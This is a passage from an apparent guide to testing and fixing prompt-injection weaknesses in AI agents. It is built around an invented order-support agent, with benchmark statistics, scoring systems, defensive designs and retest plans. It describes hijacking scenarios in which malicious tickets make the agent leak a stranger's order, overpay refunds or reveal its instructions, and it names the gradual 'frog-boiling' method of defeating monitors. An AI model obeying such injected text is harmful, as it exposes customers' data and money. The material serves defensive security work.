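Here *p* is the observed rate (0.30), *n* is the number of attempts (60) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 20 to 43%. If testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Six successes in 20 attempts would also give a rate of 30%, but with a wider interval of about 15 to 52%.

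The calculation assumes that conditions are the same for every attempt. Testers should therefore keep the model version and settings constant, and restore the sandbox's database and memory before each attempt. Otherwise, a false note left by attempt 12 could cause attempt 13 to succeed. The interval also applies only to this ticket, and a more cleverly written one could succeed more often.

Testers can overestimate a ticket's success rate if they pick the ticket with the best results and report those same results. Suppose they write 40 versions, each with a true success rate of 10%, and try each one five times. There is about a 97% chance that at least one version will succeed two or more times, which would make its rate appear to be 40% or higher. They can avoid this by using the first round only to choose a ticket, then measuring its rate with 60 new attempts.

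They should also separate different outcomes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the 57% average mentioned earlier covered five malicious tasks, including sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The rates varied widely by task, so the average was a poor guide to how much damage an attacker could do. The invented company should likewise report leaked orders separately from false notes.

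### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can send another ticket. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 43%, which puts the chance for three tries between about 49 and 81%. At 30%, nine tries are enough to raise the chance above 95%, and an attacker can submit nine tickets with almost no effort.

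The formula works when testers send the same ticket repeatedly and restore the agent before each try. It can give a badly wrong result when applied to an average over different tickets or scenarios. If three of ten tickets always work and the other seven never do, the average success rate is 30%, and it is still 30% after three tries. The formula would give 66%.

Published results show the same effect. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6 give figures for older models.

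| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

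In every row, the formula predicts more successes than the tests found, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The attack succeeds in the easy ones within the first few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on scenarios where it rarely or never works.

The formula can also underestimate the success of an attacker who reads each reply and improves the next ticket, or of one whose early failures leave something in the agent's memory. But a company that notices nine strange tickets from one customer can block that customer. The testers should therefore measure repeated attempts directly where they can, and use the formula only for a single ticket under fixed conditions.

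### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack comes from a list that testers run unchanged against each system. Fixed attacks take little effort to run and make it easy to compare systems, but a developer can train a model to resist the attacks on the list. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how the target responds and revises the next attempt, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

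CAISI's tests from January 2025 show how much more often attacks can succeed when they are written for a particular model. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo, an agent encounters malicious instructions while doing an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, travel service, chat system or bank. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best worked 81% of the time.

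They wrote the new attacks using a random selection of the workplace tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so the 81% probably didn't come from tailoring the attack to a few examples. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company. The model is long out of date, and the figure doesn't show how current models would perform, but the jump from 11% to 81% is still a strong argument against relying on a fixed list of attacks.

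Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) as showing that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. If a supplier claims that rate, the buyer should ask whether the attackers knew about the defence and had time to adjust to it.

In the Gray Swan competition, hundreds of people could adapt their attacks at the same time. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers helped design its 41 scenarios. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack, knew which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent's response before trying again. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025.

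Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about the agent. That seems only partly right, because the rates average everyone's attempts, including beginners' failures, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. An expert with the same information could well have done better than the average.

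A model with a low average attack success rate can also be vulnerable in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The risk to a company with one workflow depends heavily on whether that workflow resembles one of the 13.

The organisers later ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. If testers at the invented company start with known attacks, they should therefore prefer ones that have worked on strong models. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a good starting collection may not need to be large.

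The choice of attacks can greatly change the measured success rate. An earlier competition, described by Gray Swan (2025), collected 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a rate of about 3%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* then built a benchmark from the attacks collected in that competition and reported success rates near 100% on every agent it tested. The 3% rate counts all participants' attempts, while the benchmark uses attacks chosen to be difficult for agents to resist.

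Software can now do some of the adapting. GPT-Red sends an attack, checks the response and tries again, and OpenAI trained it against models that were being trained to resist it. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the competition's set that it hadn't trained on. According to Help Net Security, human attackers succeeded in a small share of the same set. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the invented company's testers can't use it, but they could build a weaker version from a general model and the PyRIT toolkit.

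The model that looks safest can change when attackers adapt over a conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in longer conversations, whereas Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better in the longer conversations. These aren't hijacking rates, because Cisco tested models in conversation, not agents with tools. But customers of the invented company can reply to the agent's emails, so the testers should try several tickets in a row as well as single ones.

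A drawback of adaptive testing is that two teams may put in different amounts of effort and get different results. The testers should therefore report how many people worked on each case, for how long and with what information. For example, "no success in three days by two people who could read the agent's instructions" is much more useful than "0%".

Testers can also use both methods. They could spend the first few days developing attacks, freeze the best ones, and then run each of them 60 times. After a fix, the company can rerun the frozen attacks and compare the results, though the retest will need new variants too.

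### Published measurements from 2026

Models have become much harder to hijack, at least on the developers' preferred tests. The Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security quotes rates of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of OpenAI's three variants. According to the post, preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

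More recent figures come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of model therefore still matters, especially for a company that plans to run an open model on its own servers.

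According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company writes the benchmarks itself and keeps their contents private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more credible than a developer's results on a public list, but outsiders can't easily check whether the scenarios are realistic.

Results also depend on the kind of agent the model is used in. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced that rate only to 57.1%.

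Three months later, Anthropic reported that single attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to another VentureBeat article. These figures are weak evidence that the newer model is less secure than the older one, which had a perfect score, because the attacks may have been different. The later test used Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan.

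For browser agents, the newest Anthropic results are better. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without extra safeguards, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. These safeguards check what the model reads for malicious instructions, and a separate program reviews risky actions before they run. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* goes further than 129 scenarios can justify, though the result is impressive. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software. If the invented company uses the same model without those safeguards, the 3.70% figure is closer to its situation, though its agent reads tickets instead of web pages.

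In OpenAI's tests, the failure rate depended on how the attack reached the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, and on a higher share of attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. A company whose agent reads delivery notes needs the rates for tools and outside content, so a supplier who quotes only the direct-attack rate is giving it the wrong figure.

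The software around the model, often called a harness, also affects test results. It controls what the model reads, which tools it can call and what happens after an error. In *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, Underhill (2026) reports that the security company Lasso found the harness can influence results as much as the model does. A single setting can also have a large effect. In Cisco's tests, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of attacks over several turns.

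Vendors' benchmarks come closer to business workflows but call for some caution. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and verifies results with fixed rules. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, claims that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker also recorded successes against that model, at a rate of 2.5% within 15 attempts. The claim is therefore either wrong or out of date.

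A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts and notes that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed. Willison accepts that model training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful one could cause irreversible damage. The order-support agent can't recall an email it has sent. Until engineers restrict its order lookups, a new model with a 2% attack success rate would make a leak less likely, but one successful ticket could still disclose a stranger's order.

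## Which findings should be fixed first, and how?

At the invented company, the testers have four findings to rank. They ran each test 60 times in the sandbox.

| Finding | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked order | A malicious ticket made the agent email another customer's order to the ticket's author | 18 of 60 |
| Excess refund | The agent paid two $150 refunds on a $320 order, though policy allows $200 at most | 3 of 60 |
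| Revealed instructions | The agent copied its system instructions, the company's standing orders to the model, into a reply | 45 of 60 |
| Exposed key | The refund tool wrote a reusable payment key to a log in plain text | 60 of 60 |

The company had put its $200 cap in the refund tool, which checks each refund separately and so let the second one through. Someone with the key could avoid the cap by sending requests straight to the payment company. An administrator has confirmed that the live system logs its own key the same way, and about 40 employees can open that log.

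### Why success rate gives the wrong order

Success rate alone is a poor basis for deciding what to fix first, because it ignores how much harm each repeated success adds. It ranks the exposed key first and the revealed instructions second, ahead of the leaked order. If an attacker sent 100 copies of each malicious ticket, then at the measured rates the attacker would get the same instructions 75 times, which is little better than getting them once. The other tickets would produce 30 leaks of strangers' orders and five refunds that exceed the company's policy by a total of $500.

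Success rate measures only how reliable an attack is. The owner also needs to know how much damage an attacker could do by repeating it, what access the attacker needs first, whether the company can undo the damage, and whether anyone would notice.

| | Leaked order | Exposed key | Excess refund | Revealed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable impact | Every customer's orders, a few at a time | Refunds on any order, with no cap | The price of the attacker's own orders | Help with writing better attacks |
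| Access needed | None, as anyone can send a ticket | A staff login | An order worth more than $200 | None |
| Reliability | 30% | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Can the company undo it? | No | Partly, by replacing the key and chasing payments | Partly, by chasing payments | No |
| Would anyone notice? | Probably not, because it looks like an ordinary reply | Perhaps, in the payment records | Probably, when finance checks refunds against orders | Probably not |

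The leaked order is the most serious, because any stranger can cause it and nobody can recall the email. The exposed key could cost more money, but an attacker has to get into the log first. The excess refund comes third and the revealed instructions last, as long as they contain no secrets.

The company can do the work in a different order. Engineers should replace the key first because they can do it in an afternoon, whereas limiting order lookups to one customer will take months.

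### Where assessors could differ

A careful assessor might well call the exposed key the most serious finding. If the company copies its logs to an outside supplier, or if employees can open them from home with only a password, the staff login is a weak barrier.

The revealed instructions could also rank higher, depending on what they contain. If they tell the agent not to ask for photographs of damaged goods worth less than $50, a dishonest customer can exploit that immediately. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, summarises the 2026 advice on hidden instructions. Developers should assume outsiders can discover them, keep passwords and keys out of them, and never use them as the only control on what an agent may do. A company that follows this advice loses little if the instructions leak.

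The excess refund is hard to rank because it succeeded in only 3 of 60 attempts. The measured rate is 5%, but the 95% interval is about 2 to 14%, so the true rate could be nearly three times as high. An assessor who expects an organised group to place hundreds of orders would take this more seriously than one who expects a few opportunists.

If two assessors disagree, they should compare their answers row by row. They may find that they agree about the harm and differ only about who can open the log, which an administrator can check.

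### What CVSS leaves out

Many security teams rank findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each weakness a score from 0 to 10. The base score covers how an attacker reaches the system, what privileges they need, and how much a successful attack would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of that system and others connected to it.

CVSS has no good place to record a measured success rate. Version 4.0 has two settings for the complexity of an attack and two for any special conditions it needs. A malicious ticket that succeeds 5% of the time can therefore get the same score as one that succeeds 75% of the time.

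Reversibility doesn't affect the score either. Rapid7 (2023) describes an optional Recovery metric that rates whether a system can resume service after an attack as "automatic", "user" or "irrecoverable". But the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, states that supplemental metrics like this one do not change the final score. Recovery also suits crashes better than leaks. The order-support agent would keep working normally after emailing a stranger's order, so an assessor could choose "automatic" even though nobody can reverse the leak.

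Assessors can adjust the base score for current threats and for their organisation's circumstances. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) explains that version 4.0 introduced separate names for the results, such as CVSS-B for the base score alone and CVSS-BTE for a score with both adjustments, because FIRST wanted to stress that CVSS is more than the base score. A findings report should therefore say which kind of score it gives.

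### What OWASP's score adds

OWASP has built a scoring system for agents on top of CVSS, called AIVSS. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced in *Agentic AI* on 19 March 2026. Its formula is:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS 4.0 score. *F* is the sum of ten factors that describe the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* depends on whether an exploit exists, and is 0.97 if someone has shown that the attack works. *M* is 1 if the agent has no effective protection against the attack, 0.83 if it has some, and 0.67 if it has strong, validated protection.

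The order-support agent might score 1 each for acting without approval, taking natural-language instructions, behaving inconsistently and keeping long-term memory. It might score 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context and its partly traceable decisions. The other three factors, changing identities, working with other agents and modifying itself, don't apply, so *F* is 5.5.

The CVSS score of the leaked order depends on how the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality. The score is 8.7 if the rating is high, because an attacker could eventually collect every order, and 6.9 if it is low, because each ticket reveals only one order. The corresponding AIVSS scores are 9.4 (Critical) and 8.6 (High). The revealed instructions would also have a CVSS score of 6.9 with a low rating, and the same factors would give them an AIVSS score of 8.6. Because AIVSS can give both findings the same score,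 it is not much help in deciding which to fix first.

This happens because AIVSS always ranks findings in the same order as CVSS, and pushes their scores closer together, when *F*, *T* and *M* are the same for every finding. With the values above, a one-point difference in CVSS becomes about 0.47 points. OWASP's examples avoid this by scoring the factors separately for each attack, which can change the order but requires more judgement.

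The scores in those examples still cluster at the top of the scale. Of OWASP's ten scenarios, CVSS rates three as Critical, three as High, three as Medium and one as Low, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical and three as High. OWASP tells assessors to ignore differences within a band, so the seven Critical scenarios tie for first place.

AIVSS is more useful for choosing a type of fix. In one example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the assistant's memory and other features raise the AIVSS score to 7.1. OWASP advises reducing such an agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw would barely lower the risk.

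The formula has no input for a measured success rate or for reversibility, and OWASP describes the 0.67 limit as provisional. The invented company could use AIVSS to compare its agents in a company-wide risk register, and use the table of five considerations to decide what to do about this agent. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method to go with the scores, which may suit this purpose better.

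### What each kind of fix changes

| Fix | What it does | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | Makes an action impossible for the agent | Misuse the permissions that remain | Finding another way to do any legitimate work that used it |
| Enforce a limit outside the model | Refuses calls beyond the limit | Anything within the limit | Blocks rare legitimate cases |
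| Separate untrusted text from actions | Stops the text from choosing which tools run | Influence the content of permitted actions | A redesign and a less flexible agent |
| Require human approval | Lets a person stop an action | Get past a tired or hurried approver | Staff time and delay |
| Add a filter or a second model | Flags suspicious text or actions | Reword the attack | False alarms and extra processing |
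| Change or retrain the model | Makes attacks succeed less often | Keep trying | Repeating the tests |
| Revise the instructions | Warns the model | Talk the model round | Very little |

Removing a permission or enforcing a limit closes an attack path, however persuasive the attacker is. Separating untrusted text from actions also closes one path, because the text can no longer determine which tools run, but it can still influence the content of permitted actions. The other four fixes only make an attack less likely to succeed. That may be enough if the company can repair the damage, but it is a poor permanent fix for the leaked order.

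NVIDIA's testers reached a similar conclusion. They got past written instructions and routinely defeated second models that judged the agent's actions. One method, which they call "frog-boiling", was to move an agent towards a forbidden action in small steps. The sandboxes NVIDIA recommends include one of its own products, but most of its advice doesn't require it.

A limit in ordinary code can still be wrong. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor, which ran commands on an approved list without asking. An attacker who altered the agent's environment could make one of those commands run malicious code, and Cursor would still run it without asking because the command was on the list. The cap that let the excess refund through is a simpler example.

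Human approval works best when there are few decisions and the approver can see what is wrong. The order-support agent issued 710 refunds in 90 days, or about eight a day, so one person could check them all. It also sent about 68 emails a day. Reviewing these at one minute each would take over an hour a day, and the reviewer would need to see whose order each email describes next to the recipient's name.

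If the reviewer catches nine out of ten leaks, the attack success rate drops from 30% to 3%. An attacker who sends 20 tickets still has about a 46% chance of at least one leak, unless the reviewer notices the pattern and blocks the account. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

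### The 2025 design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably secure with current language models. They propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
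| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It picks the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Malicious data changes what a planned email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document gets the wrong answer |
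| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which a second model without tools processes | The second model returns a false value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and other models | Malicious data changes the content of a planned action |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request has already influenced the first action |

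Some of these patterns are a poor fit for order support. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that having the agent plan first doesn't stop instructions injected through the user's own request. At the invented company, that request is a ticket written by a stranger.

For a customer-service chatbot, they recommend the action selector and context minimisation. The invented company could combine the two as follows:

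1. A model reads the ticket and chooses one category, such as "late parcel", "refund request" or "other".
2. Ordinary code looks up the orders that belong to the logged-in customer.
3. A second call to the model writes the reply from the category and the order's status. It never sees the ticket or the delivery note.
4. Tickets in the "other" category go to an employee.

If the lookup code, rather than the model, chooses which record to open, a malicious ticket can do little more than select the wrong category. This could be quicker than limiting the database account, because the account keeps its broad access. The company should still limit the account eventually, since a mistake in the lookup code could expose the same data.

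The new design makes the agent less helpful. A customer who asks whether a neighbour can collect a parcel would have to wait for an employee, while the current agent might answer at once. The company can run its 60 ordinary tickets through the new design and count how many the agent now handles badly or passes to staff.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call these designs provably resistant, which is fair for the particular path each pattern blocks. The last column of the table shows why the claim doesn't extend to everything an agent does.

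### CaMeL

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is the best-known system of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and it develops the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Separating the two models stops malicious text from choosing the tools but, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an attacker might still change the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it.

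Here is how it could stop the leaked order:

1. The company gives a "privileged" model a trusted request, such as "answer this ticket using its author's order".
2. That model writes a short program in restricted Python. The program reads the ticket, finds the order number, looks up the order, drafts a reply and emails it to the author.
3. A "quarantined" model with no tools extracts the order number. The malicious ticket fools it, and it returns the number of a stranger's order.
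4. The interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, looks up this order and labels it as readable only by the stranger. The draft reply inherits the label.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy compares the permitted readers with the recipient. They don't match, so the interpreter blocks the email.

The attack fails even though it fools a model in step 3. But the defence depends on accurate labels and a well-written policy. The policy can't check ownership, for example, if the order database doesn't record who owns each order.

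Later papers report that CaMeL does well on AgentDojo, the benchmark described earlier. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that CaMeL stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, while the agent performs its normal tasks about as well as it does without CaMeL. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL is much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. The same paper says the loss of usefulness is "comparatively modest" and should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

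These results are encouraging, but AgentDojo's tasks come from a trusted user, so the invented company would have to write the trusted request itself and send every ticket to the quarantined model. If an engineer instead wrote one program for all tickets, the company wouldn't need the privileged model, but it would lose the ability to make a new plan for an unusual ticket. AgentDojo scores don't show how much that would matter to the company's customers.

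Researchers are still extending the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to systems of several agents, where malicious text may reach one agent through another's output. The original system checks its policy at each tool call, so it could issue a refund and then block the email that confirms it. *CaMeLoT* aims to verify a plan before it runs, which could catch this conflict earlier. For a single workflow that must be safe within weeks, the simpler patterns are probably a better choice than either extension.

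### Fixes, owners and deadlines for the four findings

The testers report all four findings on 18 January 2027. Each fix needs one named person with the authority to make it, and a date by which it will be ready to retest.

| Finding | Fix | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed key | Replace the key and stop logging it | Head of finance, with IT | 18 January |
| Leaked order | An employee approves every reply | Head of customer support | 19 January |
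| Leaked order | Limit lookups to the logged-in customer's orders | Head of IT | 30 April |
| Excess refund | Limit the total refunded on each order | Head of finance | 5 February |
| Revealed instructions | Remove anything that would help an attacker | Head of customer support | 26 February |

To replace the exposed key, engineers should pause refunds, cancel the key, correct the logging and only then issue a new one. If they issue the new key while the refund tool is still logging it, it will appear in the log with the next refund. At eight refunds a day, a pause of a few hours would delay only a few of them. Engineers also need to delete the log entries that contain the old key and search the payment records for refunds that the agent didn't request, because somebody may have used the key already.

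NVIDIA recommends keeping keys in a dedicated secrets manager and loading them only into the memory of the program that needs them. The invented company could give the key to a small payment service that checks refund requests from the agent before passing any on. That service should also enforce the limit on each order. It would add up earlier refunds before approving another, and handle requests for the same order one at a time so that two refunds sent together couldn't both pass the check. A daily limit of $2,000 would cover ten refunds at the maximum amount and cap each day's loss from any attack that gets through.

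One piece of work would then fix most of the problems in two findings. The payment company may also be able to restrict the key, which would help if someone stole it from the new service.

The head of customer support should read the revealed instructions as a dishonest customer would and remove anything that would help one. Trying to make the model keep the instructions secret is probably a waste of effort. Even if a revised warning reduced the rate at which the model reveals them from 75% to 10%, an attacker who sent 20 tickets would have about an 88% chance of getting them.

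The company should also look for past leaks. An administrator can search the live agent's emails for orders that don't belong to the recipient, starting with the 38 unexplained lookups from the permission review. If customers' data has gone to strangers, privacy law may require the company to notify those customers or a regulator within a short time.

### How many findings companies fix

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations, all run by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Cobalt's customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language-model systems, the lowest share for any type of test. The previous year's edition reported 21%, a figure also given in Business Wire's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*.

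The typical organisation resolved 86% of its high-risk findings of all kinds. This may not be directly comparable with the 38% figure, which is a share of all AI findings rather than the rate at a typical organisation. A few customers with many open findings could pull the 38% down.

Testers also rated 32% of the findings from AI tests as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* emphasises both this difference and the low rate of repair. Cobalt sells security tests, so it benefits when readers worry about unfixed weaknesses, and its customers aren't a random sample of companies. But the figures come from actual tests, and the low resolution rate is unflattering to Cobalt's customers. The figures are decent evidence that many serious AI findings stay open, though they cover chatbots and other applications as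 well as agents, and don't show why.

Part of the explanation may be that nobody follows up. In the same report, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* lists failing to track findings until they are fixed as a common mistake. At the invented company, one person could review the table of deadlines every week and report missed dates to the senior manager who authorised the tests.

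### Temporary measures and accepted risk

The flaw that leaked the order won't be permanently fixed until 30 April, so a stranger could exploit it for more than three months. Having an employee approve every reply helps during that time. A simple program could also hold back any email that contains someone else's order number, but it would catch only some leaks, so the employee's check would still be necessary.

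A stricter option is to take order lookups away from the agent until April and have staff handle every ticket that needs one. That would stop the leak completely, but the agent would lose most of its usefulness. The company should choose this option, or turn the agent off, if the approver begins to miss leaks or the administrator finds that attackers have already used the flaw.

Temporary measures tend to become permanent, because the pressure to fix the underlying problem drops once they are in place. Each one should have an expiry date, and somebody senior should have to approve any extension.

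Until April, the company is accepting whatever risk the approver doesn't catch. OWASP recommends that someone at the right level of the organisation explicitly acknowledges, reviews and accepts such risks. It proposes a governance board that includes the heads of security, legal and privacy, and a separate committee to classify each agent. A company with four agents hardly needs both, but it needs a signature from someone with authority over customer support, finance and IT. The engineer whose deadline is slipping shouldn't accept the risk.

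The invented company's record might read as follows.

In this invented example, the chief operating officer accepts the risk that a malicious ticket causes the order-support agent to send one customer's order details to another. The acceptance lasts until 30 April 2027. In tests without human approval, this leak happened in 18 of 60 attempts. An employee now checks every reply, but the company has not yet measured how many leaks this catches. The worst credible result is that an attacker collects many customers' names, addresses and orders over several weeks. The acceptance ends early if the company changes the model, gives the agent another tool or discovers a real leak. The head of IT reports progress on the permanent fix every two weeks.

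The company is fairly free to accept a risk to its own money. For example, it might decide that an occasional excess refund costs less than the work needed to prevent it, and set aside a small sum for the losses. Customers would bear much of the harm from a leaked order, and they haven't agreed to that risk. A signed record doesn't remove the company's legal duty to protect their data, so its privacy lawyer should see the record before the chief operating officer signs it.

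## When does a retest show that a fix works?

A retest is convincing when testers have tried hard to cause the same harm by other means and failed, and the agent can still do its job. Resending the ticket that worked in January tests only that ticket, and an attacker who finds it blocked will write a different one.

Three of the invented company's five fixes are due after its authorisation expires on 29 January 2027, so the owner has to authorise new dates before those fixes can be retested.

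### Four layers of testing

| Layer | For the leaked order | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the original attack | Send the same malicious ticket | The fix doesn't work, or nobody installed it |
| Try close variants | Reword the ticket, translate it, or move the instruction to a delivery note | The fix blocks only one wording or one input |
| Adapt to the fix | Explain the fix to the testers and give them time to get round it | Another route leads to the same harm |
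| Repeat ordinary tickets and earlier attacks | Run the 60 ordinary tickets and the attacks behind the other findings | The fix broke something else |

Before replaying an attack on the repaired agent, the testers should run it against a saved copy of the old one. In January, the malicious ticket made the old agent leak an order in 18 of 60 attempts. If the attack now fails against the old agent too, something about the test has changed, and its failure against the repaired agent isn't evidence that the fix works.

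Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) met a similar limit in *SkillSecurer*, where they tested attacks on five agent skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular job) against six models. One of the five attacks failed against every model both before and after the patch, so those runs can't show whether that patch works.

The number of replays should depend on how often the attack used to succeed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check on software patches that runs each exploit ten times to catch flaws that appear only sometimes. Ten runs would almost certainly catch an attack that still succeeded 30% of the time. But the excess refund succeeded in only 5% of attempts, and ten runs would miss an attack with that true success rate about 60% of the time.

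Testers can create the variants with the method from *PatchBench* (2026), which tests repairs to chat models that answered a harmful request. A language model turns each request into 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and also writes harmless requests to check whether the repaired model refuses too much. These variants mostly change the wording, so testers of an agent should also change where the instruction appears, which tool it targets and whether the attack takes one ticket or several.

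It helps to try each variant on the old agent as well. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version of a program and failed on a version known to be fixed. The invented company can't use the second condition, because it doesn't yet know whether its agent is fixed. It also shouldn't discard an attack that works only on the new agent, since the fix may have introduced the weakness.

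The adaptive layer tests for routes that the fix left open. Suppose engineers limit order lookups to the logged-in customer, but the agent also keeps notes from earlier tickets, and some of those notes may describe other people's orders. A malicious ticket could ask for the notes and expose someone else's order even though the lookup limit works.

Repeating the ordinary tickets matters because a security fix can easily break ordinary work. Ma and colleagues had AI coding agents repair vulnerabilities that involve a language model. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. People may write better patches, but they also face a conflict between security and functionality. If the order-support agent handled 57 of 60 ordinary tickets correctly before a fix and 50 afterwards, someone should read the new failures before the company accepts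 the fix.

This layer should include earlier attacks because the findings affect the same software, so fixing one can reintroduce another. For example, the new payment service that limits refunds will hold the payment key and could write it to a log, as the old refund tool did.

### Incomplete fixes in ChatGPT and Comet

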